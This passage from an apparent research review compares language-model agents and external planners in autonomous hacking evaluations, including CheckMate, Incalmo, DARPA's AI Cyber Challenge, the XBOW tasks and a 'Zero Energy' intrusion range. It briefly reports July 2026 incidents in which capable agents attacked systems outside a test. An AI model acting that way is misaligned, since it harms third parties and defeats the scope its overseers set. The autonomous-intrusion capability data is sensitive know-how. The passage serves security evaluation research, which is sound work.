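All the models used the same simple agent, which had general security tools and a running summary of its earlier work. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to tools that couldn't identify or exploit the vulnerability, and 42% to models using the tools incorrectly. They conclude that tools limited the strongest models more than reasoning did, which agrees with what Deng and colleagues found on the XBOW tasks. However, Luo and colleagues count some planning errors as incorrect tool use, such as choosing the wrong exploit. They also report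 that models often kept adjusting a failed exploit instead of trying another, which Deng and colleagues would probably have called committing to one path too early.

Comparing the 69.3% with CheckMate's 88% on the Vulhub containers can't show what the planner added, because the two tests used different models, targets and time limits. Both figures mostly measure breaking into one machine through a known vulnerability, and CheckMate's is the stricter one because it counts attempts rather than the best of three. CheckMate's ready-made actions may explain part of the gap, since many failures on the 300 servers involved tools.

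### Finding and repairing flaws in software

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, the systems found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

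The systems combined language models with conventional program analysis. One common method was fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Language models can suggest inputs more likely to reach a flaw and write a repair once the fuzzer finds one. Ordinary software can then check whether the repaired program still fails on the same input and passes its other tests.

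As in CheckMate, a language model makes proposals and a conventional program restricts or checks them. The check is much stronger in the software competition, because running a program on a given input shows whether it crashes, while CheckMate's planner relies on a description of the network that may be wrong. The teams were also searching code they could read, rather than choosing a route through machines they hadn't yet discovered. The final is good evidence for combining the two kinds of tool, but it can't show whether an external planner helps with an intrusion.

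### What these results mean for external planners

Few of these evaluations compared a language model with an external planner:

| Evaluation | What the researchers compared | External planner |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Three OpenAI models | None |
| The Last Ones | Successive models and token budgets | None |
| Stanford network | Professionals and complete agent systems | Incalmo's path search, in one failed run |
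| 300 servers | 19 models in one scaffold | None |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Complete systems for finding and repairing flaws | None |
| XBOW tasks (Dhakal and colleagues) | Plain coding agents and published scores of specialised systems | PentestGPT v2's tree search |

The XBOW study comes closest to a decisive comparison. Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex's scores with those published for PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA, matching the underlying models as closely as possible. They found that specialised systems can still solve more tasks and may cost less for what they achieve. But newer models improved plain Codex substantially, and with GPT-5.5 it outperformed the specialised systems in some comparisons. Adding security-specific instructions to Codex didn't raise its score.

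Some of that evidence compares a plain agent using a newer model with a specialised system using an older one, and the specialised system might improve just as much with the newer model. Some of the comparisons also combine Codex's results from two passes, which favours it over a system scored on one. Most XBOW tasks are too short to need much planning.

The 2026 results do refute the stronger claim that language models can't complete a long intrusion unless separate software plans it for them. Much of the support for that claim came from shell agents that captured almost nothing on MHBench, but those agents used 2025 models and had 75 minutes per trial. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted about twelve times as long, so some of the earlier failures may be due to short trials as well as weaker models.

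On Zero Energy, a planner couldn't raise GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, which is already 100%, but it might still reduce the 15 hours and $168 that a typical run takes. CheckMate cut both time and cost by about half on tasks that Claude Code could already solve. Similar savings are much less certain on a network like Zero Energy, because a library of known actions would contain less of what the attack requires.

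Planners also have the advantage that an exhaustive search can list every route in their model of the network. Defenders want to know about every serious route, but a count of solved runs doesn't measure this coverage because a language model needs only one route to solve a range. Incalmo's language model often stopped after capturing one asset, and 12 successful runs on Zero Energy don't show whether newer models search more thoroughly.

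The case for a human-written task order is weaker than the case for a planner. In Mamun and colleagues' experiment, the expert's list had an advantage partly because it drew on inside knowledge. AISI had planted no route in Zero Energy, so an expert would have had to find one before writing such a list. A wrong guess could have kept the models away from the routes they found. A prescribed order is still useful for reproducing a known attack.

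People still need to set the scope. A model that can invent new techniques is harder to confine with a list of permitted methods, and the incidents of July 2026 showed that capable agents may attack systems outside a test. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, so the models could choose their own route but could not reach anyone else's network over it.
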